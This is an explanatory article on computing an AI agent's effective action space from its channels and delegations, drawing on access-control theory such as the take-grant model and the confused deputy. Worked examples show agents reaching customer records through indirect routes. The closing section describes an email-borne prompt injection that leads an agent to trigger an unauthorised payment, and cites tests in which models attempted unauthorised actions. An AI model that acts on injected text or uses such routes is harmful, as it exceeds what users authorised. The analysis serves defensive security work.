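# Deriving an AI agent's effective action space from its communication and delegation channels

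## The method and a small worked example

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, with little human direction between actions. In an LLM agent, that model is a large language model, which produces text. Surrounding software turns parts of the text into actions, such as running a command, changing a file or sending a message to another program.

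An agent's nominal action space is the set of actions that its documentation or configuration lists as directly available. Its effective action space covers every outcome it can bring about, either directly or through the programs, agents and people that act on what it sends them, some of whose actions are not on that list. An analyst can derive the effective action space by writing down what each message, tool call, credential and resource lets others do, and then working out where those responses lead in combination. Researchers in access control, the branch of computer security concerned with who may do what to which resource, have studied the same problem for ordinary programs since the 1970s.

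### Agents, tools and credentials

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, divides an LLM agent into the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Some systems can also start further agents, called sub-agents, to do part of a task. This is a form of delegation, which means handing a task, with or without access rights, to another agent, a program or a person.

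A tool is a function that the surrounding software lets the model call, for example to query a database, use another program's interface or run a calculation. Many agents find and use tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard in which each tool has a unique name and a schema that describes the data it works with.

A credential, such as a password, secret key or access token, is data that a service accepts as proof that whoever presents it may use the service. According to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Model Context Protocol authorises agents mainly through OAuth, a standard for generating and delivering authorisation tokens. Older systems often use a fixed key instead. A writer for the technology publisher O'Reilly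 points out that such a key grants access to a service without identifying who is using it or for what purpose. An agent that finds one in a file can therefore use the service if it also has a network route to it.

An agent's tool list understates what the agent can cause because it describes each call but not what happens afterwards. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case. The coding agent OpenCode has a Plan configuration that blocks the built-in file editor, but the agent can still change files through its shell, a command line that can run almost anything, or by delegating to other agents that still have the editor. Anyone who knows what a shell does could have spotted this from the tool list, but longer chains are harder to see. *The Agent Access Model*, by Matt Silverlock of the network company Cloudflare, describes an agent that invokes a tool, which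 invokes another agent, which calls an outside service on behalf of the person who made the original request. The first agent's tool list includes only the first of these calls.

### Permission and authority

Permission is what a party may do directly, such as calling a service, while authority is what it can cause, including effects produced by the services and parties it calls on. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* adapts these terms from earlier work by Bishop and Snyder and illustrates them with a password file on a Unix computer. Alice has permission to read the file, but Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission to. His authority depends on both permissions (Alice may read the file and talk to Bob) and behaviour (Alice chooses to pass the text on).

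Specialists still debate the distinction between permission and authority. When Nicol (2026), in *Permity*, proposed on an access control mailing list that the two words be merged, Alan Karp replied with an example. Program A has permission to call program B, which updates a database whenever A calls it. A therefore has authority to make that update, although it has no permission to access the database. Karp added that A's authority changes if B starts behaving differently, even though A's permission stays the same.

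In his other example, only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a site's home page. But the web server sends the file's contents to anyone who requests the page, so someone who looked only at permissions would wrongly conclude that the file is a safe place for secrets.

In this usage, "authority" does not imply approval. Matt Rice objected in the same thread that the word sounds like "authorised" and said he would prefer "ability". He also disputed Miller's claim that permission never exceeds authority. Rice was thinking of systems where a policy allows an action on a resource that the party has no way of reaching. Their disagreement is largely about what counts as a permission, but it shows why an analysis should start with the actions the agent can actually perform rather than everything a policy document would allow.

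### The five steps

1. List the channels. A channel is anything through which the agent affects another party or system: a message, a tool call, a credential or a shared resource such as a folder. The list should also name who or what is at the other end. Chen and colleagues use the term principal for a participant, human or software, to which a system grants rights and attributes actions.

2. State what each recipient can do with what it receives. The O'Reilly article describes a finance assistant with access to a customer transactions database. It asks a summarising agent to summarise recent transactions, and the summarising agent now works on customer records that no policy ever opened to it. The author calls this a "ghost permission". An entry reading "can message the summarising agent" would miss it.

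3. Write propagation rules. A propagation rule is a statement that holding certain abilities makes a further ability or outcome available. Some rules need only one ability. A conjunctive rule needs two or more at once, as when a key is useless without a route to the lock.

4. Compute the closure, the set reached by applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new is added.

5. Trace each unwanted outcome back to the rules it depends on. An operator can then see which rule to break, by removing a credential, closing a connection or putting a check in the way.

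The rules in step three are either mechanical or behavioural. A mechanical rule holds whatever anyone decides, because software enforces it. For example, a server that runs every program submitted to it will run the next one too. A behavioural rule holds only if another agent or a person chooses to respond in a certain way. This distinction follows Miller and Shapiro's reasoning. An analyst can set an outer limit on a program's authority from the arrangement of permissions alone, which amounts to assuming that every program involved is hostile. Knowing how some of the programs behave allows a tighter limit, but that limit is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it.

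For step four, Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives an exact definition. Write A for the set of starting abilities and S → T for a rule under which the abilities in S together make everything in T available. The closure of A is the smallest set C that meets two conditions:

- C contains everything in A.
- For every rule S → T, if C contains all of S, then C contains all of T.

The method starts with C₀ = A. Each round forms the next set by adding the results of every rule whose conditions the current set already meets. If the list of possible abilities and outcomes is finite, the process must stop, because every round before the last adds at least one item and no round removes any. Spera's own example is a travel-booking system that grows from two abilities to twelve in five rounds.

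Giving the agent another starting ability, or adding a rule, can enlarge the closure but never shrink it.

The method simplifies by assuming that nothing ever leaves the set. In practice, credentials expire and operators revoke access. Silverlock's proposed design also cuts off outside destinations once an agent has read protected data. A closure computed from the rules above would still combine the data with the outside connection, although the agent never holds both at once. The method therefore over-approximates, so it may list unreachable outcomes, but within its model it misses no reachable one. Miller and Shapiro describe a conservative limit on future permissions as giving a reliable "no" or a "maybe", and a closure does the same. An outcome outside the set is a "no", provided the channels and rules are right, and one inside it is a "maybe" that someone needs to look into.

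### A coding agent with four abilities

In this constructed example, a company runs a coding agent that can read a repository (a project's stored source code), open a pull request (a proposal to change that code), post in the team's chat and start a helper program. Those four abilities are its nominal action space. An analyst who has studied the systems around the agent writes down seven rules.

1. Opening a pull request gives code run by the test system, which automatically runs whatever code a pull request contains.
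2. Code run by the test system gives a database credential. The test system keeps one in its settings, and the agent can read the output of its own tests.
3. Starting a helper gives network access. The agent itself has no outside connection, but the helper has one and executes any command the agent passes to it.
4. A database credential and network access together give customer records.
5. A post in the team chat gives approval from a maintainer, a person who decides which changes to accept.
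6. A pull request and a maintainer's approval together give deployed code.
7. Deployed code gives the ability to write to production, the live system that customers use.

Rules 4 and 6 are conjunctive. Rule 5 is behavioural because a maintainer has to read the message and agree to it. The other six are mechanical. The analyst computes the closure first without rule 5 and then with it.

| Round | Added without rule 5 | Total | Added with rule 5 | Total |
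|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The four listed abilities | 4 | The four listed abilities | 4 |
| 1 | Code run by the test system; network access | 6 | Code run by the test system; network access; maintainer's approval | 7 |
| 2 | Database credential | 7 | Database credential; deployed code | 9 |
| 3 | Customer records | 8 | Customer records; writing to production | 11 |

A fourth round adds nothing in either case, so the closures contain 8 and 11 items.

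The agent can reach customer records without anyone's agreement. No entry in its tool list mentions a database, and neither the pull request nor the helper looks alarming on its own. The danger comes from rule 4, which joins two routes that a reviewer would probably have checked at different times. Silverlock warns of a similar pairing, in which an agent that can both query a database and reach the outside network can copy out a whole table before controls tuned for human users react. He adds that careful control of tool calls achieves nothing if the agent can still open any network connection. Cloudflare sells network controls, so his emphasis is no surprise, but his point holds in this example because supervising all four of the agent's listed tools would not by itself close the helper's connection.

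Writing to production, however, depends on the maintainer. If we leave out rule 5, we assume that maintainers never approve the agent's requests, and if we include it, we assume that they always do. A real maintainer would approve a spelling correction but might reject a change that opened a back door. The totals of 8 and 11 are therefore the ends of a range, and narrowing it would require evidence about how maintainers respond to such messages.

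Tracing access to the customer records back through the rules shows that it depends on all four. Rule 4 gives access but requires the credential and the network connection. The credential comes from rule 2, which relies on rule 1, and the connection comes from rule 3. Breaking any one of these rules therefore blocks access. If the company removes the database credential from the test system, rule 2 no longer applies, and the totals fall to 6 without the behavioural rule and 9 with it. Both sets lose the credential and the customer records, but the larger set still includes writing to production, which depends on neither.

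Closing the helper's connection, which removes rule 3, gives the same totals of 6 and 9, but it is the weaker repair. The agent still holds a working database credential, which would become useful again if the analyst has overlooked another route to the network. Removing the credential instead leaves the agent with a connection but no way to log in to the database. The totals don't reflect this difference because they give a network connection the same weight as a database full of customer records. They are useful for checking the arithmetic but should not be used as a risk score.

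Sorting rules into mechanical and behavioural needs equal care. Rule 3 counts as mechanical only because the helper executes any command it receives. If the helper were an LLM agent that could decline, rule 3 would also be behavioural. The closure under mechanical rules alone would then contain only 6 items, customer records would not be among them, and the finding that the agent needs nobody's agreement would no longer hold.

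### What the result depends on

How much an operator should rely on such figures depends on three questions. Research on access control and the record of agents in 2026 are both relevant to them.

An omitted channel can make the closure too small but never too large, because adding a channel can only enlarge it. This is the dangerous kind of error, since the analysis may rule out an outcome that the agent might be able to reach. Omissions are a real risk, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents may start secondary tasks, create sub-agents or follow long chains of delegation that operators cannot always see, and that tools may act outside the monitored part of the system. The list of outcomes is also incomplete. Chen and colleagues hold that no finite assessment can exhaust the resources and environments of a general-purpose system, so they measure against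 a declared list of outcomes. This makes configurations comparable but leaves any outcome not on the list unexamined.

The seven rules above may be missing one. Code deployed to production can often read the customer database, because serving customers requires it, and no rule records this. If we add a rule from deployed code to customer records, removing the credential from the test system is no longer enough to keep the records out of the agent's reach. The agent can still reach them if a maintainer approves its change, which makes the larger total 10, not 9. A rule that was correct when the analyst wrote it can also go out of date. As Karp's database example shows, when a service changes its behaviour, the authority of everyone who calls it changes too, with no visible change in their permissions.

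With eleven items and seven rules, this example's closure is small enough to compute by hand. But the argument that the rounds must end assumed a fixed, finite list of abilities and outcomes. That assumption fails when a helper can start its own helpers, each with new access rights to pass on.

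## Two access-control models of the 1970s: one undecidable, one solvable in linear time

Access-control researchers faced the problem of helpers that start further helpers in the 1970s, when they studied programs that create new files and processes and give one another rights over them. Their "safety question" was whether a given party could ever obtain a given right. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no procedure can answer this question for every system. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* reports that, in the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented the take-grant model, a specific system for which a program can answer the question in time proportional to the system's size. The take-grant model also puts no limit on creation, so the difference must lie in the rules for passing rights on.

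### The access matrix

Harrison and colleagues described a protection system as a table, the access matrix. It has a row for each subject (an active party, such as a running program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell lists the rights, such as read or own, that the row's subject has over the column's object. Subjects are also objects, so one subject can hold rights over another.

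A finite set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they all are, carries out a fixed list of operations. An operation can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. Commands contain no loops and cannot check that a right is absent.

For example, a process called Sam runs a command that creates a file called Code and gives Sam the right "own" over it. To let another process, Joe, execute the file, Sam runs a second command, which checks that Sam owns Code and enters "execute" in Joe's row. Commands resemble propagation rules, and a command with several conditions is a conjunctive rule, but commands can also delete rights and add new parties.

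A command leaks a right if it enters that right in a cell of the access matrix that did not already hold it. A system is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can leak it. Harrison and colleagues noted that leaks are not necessarily bad, since owners often want to share their files. They advised removing trusted subjects from the matrix before testing for safety, because otherwise the answer is trivially "unsafe": an owner can always give a right away.

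### How a matrix can imitate a computer

The undecidability proof relies on the Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol. A head reads one cell at a time, and the machine is in one of a finite number of states. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine what the machine writes, which state it enters and whether the head moves left or right. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will reach a chosen final state.

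Harrison and colleagues use one subject to represent each tape cell that the Turing machine's head has visited. Each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell is represented by a right that the cell's subject holds over itself. The subject for the cell under the head also holds a right that stands for the machine's state, and a right called end marks the last subject.

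Suppose a machine in state q reads X, writes Y, enters state p and moves left. The matching command checks that subject s1 owns s2 and that s2 holds q and X over itself. It then replaces X with Y, deletes q and gives p to s1.

| Subject | Rights over itself before the move | Rights over itself after the move |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | W | W, p |
| s2 | X, q | Y |
| s3 | Y | Y |
| s4 | Z, end | Z, end |

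When the head moves right past s4, a different command creates a new subject for the next cell. At most one command applies at any time, so the changes to the matrix match the machine's steps. The right that stands for the final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that decided safety in every case would therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

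The question can still be answered in particular cases. Harrison and colleagues compared the situation with programming languages, where no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but a designer can write a particular grammar and prove that it is not. However, they also showed that the question can be undecidable even for a single fixed set of commands when the starting matrix varies.

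A program that tries every sequence of commands will eventually find a leak if the system is unsafe, but it may run forever if the system is safe. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (Amthor, 2017) adapts a more selective search to SELinux, an access-control system for Linux. The search links each command to the commands whose conditions it helps to meet, then tries sequences that follow those links. It can show a policy's author how a leak happens but cannot confirm that a policy is safe.

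### Which restrictions help

Harrison and colleagues also looked for restricted systems in which the question is decidable. Two sets of lecture slides, Purdue University's *Safety Analysis in HRU* and *Decidability* (2014), add results for systems that never delete rights or destroy subjects and objects.

| Restriction on commands | Can a procedure answer the safety question? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
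| No deleting or destroying | No, even with at most two conditions per command |
| No deleting or destroying, and one condition per command | Yes |
| No creating | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete |
| One operation per command | Yes, but finding a leak is NP-complete if the commands are part of the input |

A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method always finds one quickly. PSPACE-complete problems are probably harder. They are the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the input, and the known methods can take exponential time.

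Ruling out deletion is therefore not enough to make the question decidable. The closure method also never removes anything, but it is sure to stop only because its list of abilities is finite. Ruling out creation does make the question decidable, because the number of possible matrices is then finite. Real computers have limited storage, so the question is in principle decidable for them, but Harrison and colleagues warned that this does not make it easy to answer.

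Allowing only one operation per command keeps the search short. The authors argued that a leak then needs at most one new subject, and that no command has to enter a right that is already there. They calculated an upper limit on the number of commands before the leak:

g × (number of subjects + 1) × (number of objects + 1) + 1

Here g is the number of kinds of right, and the objects include the subjects. With Sam, Joe, the file Code and four kinds of right, the limit is 4 × 3 × 4 + 1 = 49. For any fixed set of commands, a program can answer the question in time polynomial in the size of the matrix. But Harrison and colleagues admitted that such systems are not very realistic, since a single command cannot both create a file and record who owns it.

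Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found an error in the argument for this limit. The argument assumes that deleting a right never helps to cause a leak. Their counterexample has one subject, which starts with a right over itself, and two commands, one that deletes the right and one that enters it. Re-entering the right after deleting it counts as a leak under the 1976 definition, because the cell was empty just before, and this leak cannot happen without the deletion. Their corrected proof gives somewhat longer limits in some cases, and the problem remains NP-complete.

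They also argued for a different definition, under which a system is unsafe only if a right can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start. The subject in their counterexample only regains a right it started with, so the counterexample no longer counts as a leak and the original proof works. This definition is also closer to an analyst's question of what an agent could gain.

A second error was in Harrison and colleagues' claim that their general test could answer questions about one particular object. Tripunitara and Li found five flaws in the translation between the two kinds of question. They proved in a different way that the narrower question is also undecidable, even if it names the subject, the object and the right.

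### The take-grant model

In the take-grant model, four fixed rules replace the matrix's freely chosen commands. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, represents a system as a graph whose nodes are subjects or objects. An arrow from one node to another carries the rights that the first has over the second, including read (r), write (w), take (t) and grant (g). The rules are:

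- Take: if subject x has take over y, and y has a right over z, x can acquire that right over z.
- Grant: if subject x has grant over y, and x has a right over z, x can give y that right over z.
- Create: a subject can create a new node and give itself any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can delete any of its own rights over another node.

Only subjects can apply the rules, but objects can hold rights for subjects to take. Two cooperating subjects can also pass rights against the direction of an arrow by creating a new node as a go-between, so it does not matter which way the arrow between them points or whether it carries take or grant.

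Objects cannot cooperate, so direction matters on any path through them. Bishop's theorem describes the paths that work in the following terms.

- A tg-path is a sequence of distinct nodes in which each neighbouring pair has an arrow, in either direction, carrying take or grant.
- An island is a group of subjects connected by tg-paths that pass only through subjects, and it includes every subject that they connect. Any right that one member has, the others can obtain.
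- A bridge is a tg-path between two subjects along which a right can pass. Its arrows may all be takes pointing forwards or all takes pointing backwards. It may also have exactly one grant, pointing either way, with any number of forward takes before it and backward takes after it.
- An initial span leads from a subject along any number of forward takes and then one forward grant. The subject can deliver a right to the node at the far end.
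- A terminal span leads from a subject along forward takes only. The subject can fetch a right from the node at the far end.

According to the theorem, x can obtain a right over y if it already has that right, or if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Some node s has the right over y.
2. Some subject p′ either is x or has an initial span to x.
3. Some subject s′ either is s or has a terminal span to s.
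4. A chain of islands, each connected to the next by a bridge, leads from the island containing p′ to the island containing s′. If both are in the same island, no bridge is necessary.

Otherwise, no sequence of the four rules can give x the right.

### A graph with six nodes

In a constructed example, the subjects are an agent A, its helper H and a build server B. The objects are a shared folder F, a vault V and a database D of customer records.

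A —g→ H —t→ F ←g— B —t→ V —r→ D

The agent can obtain the right to read the database because all four conditions hold. The vault has that right, so it is s. The build server has a terminal span to the vault, so it is s′, and the agent is p′. The agent and its helper form one island, and the build server forms another. The path from H through F to B is a bridge, with a forward take followed by a backward grant. The following steps transfer the right.

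1. B takes the right to read D from V.
2. B grants this right to F.
3. H takes it from F.
4. A creates a new node N, with take and grant over it.
5. A grants H the right to grant to N.
6. H grants the right to read D to N.
7. A takes that right from N.

Steps 4 to 7 pass the right backwards along the arrow from A to H.

If H had grant over the folder instead of take, the answer would be no, because both H and B could put rights into the folder but neither could take them out. The answer would also be no if both had only take, because they could take rights out but neither could put any in. A reviewer who knew only that H and B share a folder could not tell these cases apart.

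### Why the test is fast

A program that tried out the rules might never finish, because subjects can keep creating nodes forever. The theorem avoids this because all four conditions concern the starting graph. To check them, a program can search outwards from x. At each node, it needs to track only how much of a span or bridge it has completed, for instance whether it has crossed the grant. There are only a few such stages, so the program crosses each arrow at most a fixed number of times. Bishop's test therefore takes linear time, meaning that doubling the size of the graph roughly doubles the work.

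Other methods can be slower. *Analysis of access in the Take-Grant model* (2012) describes algorithms whose running time grows with up to the fourth power of the number of nodes.

New nodes can serve as go-betweens, like N in the example, but the theorem already accounts for them. No rule can produce a right over an existing node unless some node already has that right over it, and a new node has no rights until another node passes it some. The test therefore still works if an agent starts a thousand helpers, provided the helpers obtain rights only through these four rules.

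Bishop links the model's decidability to its having one operation per rule. But the create rule performs two operations in Harrison and colleagues' terms, because it adds a node and gives the creator rights over that node. They excluded a very similar file-creation command from their one-operation class. The take and grant rules also have two conditions each, and systems with two conditions per command can be undecidable even without deletion.

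The take-grant model's small, fixed set of rules better explains the difference. There are four rules, and only take and grant ever make a further transfer possible. The undecidability proof needs commands that respond to particular combinations of rights, such as a subject holding both q and X, and the take-grant model doesn't allow anyone to add such commands.

The theorem also assumes that every subject cooperates. In the example, the build server must put the right in the folder and the helper must pick it up, but either might not. Assuming cooperation spares the analyst from predicting what each subject will do, but a positive result then shows only that the right can be transferred if they all cooperate. Allowing for a subject that refuses requires a model of how that subject behaves.

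### Passing on information instead of rights

A user may learn what is in a file without having the right to read it, as Bob does in the password-file example. Bishop and Snyder (1979) added this possibility to the take-grant model in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*. They use "authority" to mean rights that the protection system records, which Miller and Shapiro would call "permission".

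In their example, Charlie copies a private file into a mailbox that he shares with Baker. The copy may be incomplete, and later changes to the original will not appear in it. A third user, Abel, has the take right over Baker, so he can take Baker's right to read the mailbox and see the copy too, even if Charlie meant it only for Baker.

Bishop and Snyder wrote four rules for such flows. Each lets x learn information from z.

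| Rule | What must already be possible | Which parties must be subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Post | x can read y, and z can write to y | x and z |
| Pass | y can read z and write to x | y |
| Spy | x can read y, and y can read z | x and y |
| Find | z can write to y, and y can write to x | y and z |

The post rule describes the mailbox, and the pass rule describes a go-between who copies material from one place to another. Each rule adds a dashed arrow to the graph to show that information could flow, and later rules can use that arrow. But a dashed arrow is not a right, so nobody can take or grant it.

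These rules also have an exact test, which a program can run in linear time. Information can reach p from q if and only if p can read q directly, or a path leads from p to q on which every step is a read or a write by a subject that moves information towards p. Two objects can never be neighbours on such a path, because a file cannot copy itself into another file.

To see what these rules add, suppose the company in the six-node example replaces the take and grant rights over the shared folder with ordinary read and write rights.

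A —g→ H —r→ F ←w— B —t→ V —r→ D

There is no longer a tg-path between the helper and the build server, so the agent cannot obtain the right to read the database. The build server can still take that right from the vault, read the records and write them into the folder, where the helper can read them. In Bishop and Snyder's terms, post connects H to B, and spy then connects H to D. The agent can create a file it can read, then grant the helper the right to write to it. Applying post and spy again connects A to D. The agent therefore learns the contents of the customer records without having permission to read the database.

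Messages and shared files are therefore channels even when they transfer no rights. Bishop and Snyder called their four rules a representative sample and warned that real systems may allow other flows. Their rules also track information only as far as its reader, so the analyst needs a separate behavioural rule for cases where the reader acts on a message, as the maintainer in the coding-agent example does by approving a change.

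### The same question in a current standard

The safety question still takes a lot of computation to answer for systems in use today. Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), an American National Standards Institute standard, bases access on attributes such as a user's role or a document's security level. Its policies form a graph, and a user can access a resource if a suitable path connects them. Commands can change this graph. Tan, Davies and colleagues studied how hard it is to tell whether any sequence of commands could open a new path in *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025).

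Deciding whether a policy is safe is possible, but coNP-complete, when the list of possible users, resources and attributes is finite and each command performs one operation. A list of commands can prove that a policy is unsafe, and a computer can check that list quickly. Nobody knows a quick method that always confirms that a safe policy is safe.

The difficulty comes from conditions that require something to be absent, which Harrison and colleagues' commands could not express. Organisations need such conditions to separate roles, for example so that whoever prepares a paycheck cannot also authorise it. The proof uses three-colouring, an NP-complete problem in which each node of a network must be given one of three colours so that no two connected nodes match. Tan and colleagues turned each choice of colour into a choice between connections that cannot exist together. A path to the resource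 can then open only if a valid colouring exists.

Tan and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that lists every set of compatible connections that cannot be made larger, then looks for a new path in each. It is much faster than trying all combinations but still takes exponential time in the worst case. If each of twenty users can hold only one of three roles (teacher, student or staff), the roles alone give 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. They concluded that such ordinary groups of roles bring the algorithm close to its worst case. They had not yet tested it on real or synthetic policies, so it is unclear how often it would be too slow in practice.

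An analyst who can accept an over-approximation can use a faster method. It builds a graph of every connection that the commands could ever create, ignoring the commands' conditions, and then runs an ordinary, fast search for a path from a user to a resource. If the search finds no path, no sequence of commands can open one. If it finds one, the analyst still has to check whether all the connections in the path can exist at the same time.

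## The compiler that misused its own access: modelling what other parties will do

Whether a program will cooperate in passing on access or information depends on how its programmers wrote it, and an analyst who knows how it was written can rule out some paths in an access graph. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example of a program that cooperated when it should not have, and papers on LLM agents still call the problem "the confused deputy".

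### The compiler and the billing file

Norm Hardy set his story at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. He called the story "nearly true" because he had changed some inessential details.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.
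2. Tymshare's engineers wanted to know which language features people used, so they made the compiler record this in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To make this possible, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory.
3. SYSX also contained BILL, the file of billing information, which ordinary users had no right to change.
4. A user who had learned the file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output.
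5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, which covered the whole directory, and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

An audit of the user's rights would have missed this route, because the list of files the user could write to correctly omitted BILL. The ability to overwrite BILL came from a conjunctive rule that combined the user's choice of output file with the compiler's licence over SYSX. The rule is mechanical, because the compiler wrote to whatever file the user named. Adding the licence therefore changed the authority of everyone who could run the compiler. Hardy pointed out that the output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when someone added the licence.

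The operating system could have stopped the write by checking the user's rights instead of the compiler's. But then the compiler could not have recorded its statistics, since users had no right to write to STAT either. Hardy concluded that the problem arose because the compiler had two sources of authority, the user's rights and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using for each file. A confused deputy acts on someone else's behalf but uses its own rights where it should use only that person's.

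Checking file names would not have solved the problem. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, some might have had legitimate access to SYSX itself, and BILL was not the only sensitive file there. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its licence and the user's rights, but some programs turned out to need more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and permit its use, so a user who has no capability for BILL has nothing to pass to the compiler.

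Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell passes two file names to `cp`, which must therefore be able to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes the open files to `cat`. `cat` needs no other access, although Unix still gives it all of the user's rights.

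### Bounds from connections and from behaviour

Tymshare's new system call did not remove any of the compiler's permissions. The compiler could still write to BILL, and users could still send it requests, so a graph of permissions is the same before and after the repair. Under Bishop and Snyder's rules for information flow, a user's data could reach BILL in both cases. Only the compiler's behaviour had changed. Miller and Shapiro argue that formal research had ignored such behaviour for 30 years, and had therefore "proved" that capability systems could not enforce certain policies that programmers were already enforcing with them.

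Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, proposed formal definitions of permission and authority, using a small model of an object-oriented programming language. They also defined four kinds of bound. In Miller and Shapiro's informal account, the ideas behind them are these:

- A current bound covers what the present connections allow.
- An eventual bound also covers connections that the parties may later pass to one another.
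- A topological bound uses only the pattern of connections.
- A behavioural bound also uses knowledge of what some of the parties will do.

An analyst combines a time with a type of evidence, for example to find a topological bound on eventual authority.

In a constructed example with three parties, an agent can call an order service, and the order service can read and change a customer database. The agent has no connection to the database. The order service's code accepts an order number, returns that order's delivery status and does nothing else.

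| Question about the agent | Topological bound | Behavioural bound |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have permission to use the database now? | No | No |
| Could it gain that permission later? | Maybe, because the service could pass on its connection | No |
| What might it learn from the database? | Everything | The delivery status of any order |
| What might it change in the database? | Everything | Nothing |

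Current permission depends only on the present connections, so both bounds agree on it. For everything else the behavioural bound is smaller, and the analyst can find it without knowing anything about the agent. But this bound holds only if the service follows its code whatever the agent sends.

In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) calls a program defensively consistent if it never gives incorrect service to well-behaved clients, however its other clients behave. It may still stop giving service altogether. His example is a counter that either correctly reports how often other programs have called it or raises an error. A program can guarantee this property only if the components it relies on also work correctly. Miller notes that programs running under the same user account are usually not protected from one another in this way, because each can corrupt components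 that the others rely on. If the agent in the example ran under the same account as the order service, it might be able to rewrite the service's code, and the smaller bound would no longer hold.

### Describing behaviour with rules

*A Practical Formal Model for Safety Analysis in Capability-Based Systems* (Spiessens and Van Roy, 2005) describes behaviour in a form that a program can compute with. It starts from the take-grant model and replaces that model's four rights with one, the right to call another party. The effect of a call then depends on how both parties behave.

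In each action, a party either calls or answers, gives or receives, and handles either data or access to other parties. This makes eight kinds of action, such as giving data when answering. The analyst marks each kind as possible or ruled out, so a party can have any of 2⁸ = 256 descriptions. Data or access can pass between two parties only if one has access to the other and their descriptions match, with one able to give what the other can receive. If the analyst knows nothing about a party, all eight kinds remain possible. A description therefore records only what a party will not do, and the result over-approximates what the party will do.

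In the order example, the agent's behaviour is unknown, so the model allows it all eight actions. The order service has three: it receives and gives data when answering the agent, and it receives data when calling the database. The service never gives access to anything, so the agent cannot obtain a connection to the database. The service also gives no data to the database, so the agent cannot change the records. But data can pass from the database through the service to the agent, and the model treats a delivery status and a home address alike. Under this model, the agent could therefore learn everything in the database. This bound is smaller than the topological one but larger than the one from reading the service's code.

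Even the result about changes needs care, because Spiessens and Van Roy warn that making a call can itself convey information. If the database logs queries, the log will include the order number that the agent chose, so the analyst must also allow the service to give data when calling. The model then shows that the agent could influence the database, but it doesn't distinguish a new log entry from an altered price. The analyst can fix this by splitting the database into records that only give data and a log that only receives it.

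The eight actions were too coarse for one of Spiessens and Van Roy's test cases. A program called Alice must let a second program, Bob, use a third, Carol, in a way that Alice can later revoke. Alice gives Bob access to a caretaker, which forwards Bob's requests to Carol until Alice turns it off. The caretaker must be able to give Bob whatever Carol returns, including access to other programs, but never direct access to Carol. With only the eight actions, a caretaker that can give Bob access to other programs in its answers can also give Bob direct access to Carol.

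Spiessens and Van Roy therefore introduced rules with conditions. One lets the caretaker give an item to its caller if the caretaker received that item by calling Carol. Such rules, known as Horn clauses, have the same form as propagation rules, and a program can compute their closure because the model allows only a finite number of facts. Since a closure only grows, the model cannot directly represent Alice turning the caretaker off. They proposed modelling the caretaker before and after this moment as two separate parties.

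Later research has used other tools for the same purpose. Murray (2010), in *Analysing the Security Properties of Object-Capability Patterns*, described such designs in CSP, a mathematical language for communicating processes, and used an automatic checker to test whether they enforce the properties they should.

### When the deputy is a language model

Suppose the company replaces the order service with an LLM agent that has the same database connection and a prompt telling it to give callers only the delivery status. The topological bound stays the same because the connections do. The behavioural bound relied on code that an analyst could read and show to return only the delivery status. A prompt gives no such guarantee, because it is only part of the text that the model responds to, and callers supply some of the rest. In Spiessens and Van Roy's terms, the LLM agent is an unknown party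 with all eight actions open to it, so the topological bound is again the only sound one.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies further differences from Hardy's case. An LLM agent's decisions depend on the prompt and are probabilistic, its authority may come through a chain of people, operators, sub-agents and services, and an attacker's request can arrive inside a document or email. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent but omits the restriction that the user authorised only reading. The finance agent's payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can verify the caller's identity but cannot detect that an email prompted the call.

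Tests of a model's behaviour can help an operator decide which possible outcomes to deal with first, but they cannot rule an outcome out, because an attacker can try wording that the tests did not include. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarises tests in which a model read material containing instructions for an unauthorised action. One model never attempted the action, but in a separate comparison another model's rate of attempts rose from 28% to 100% when the text presented the same action as necessary for the user's task. The tests used one author's scenarios, each lasting a single turn.

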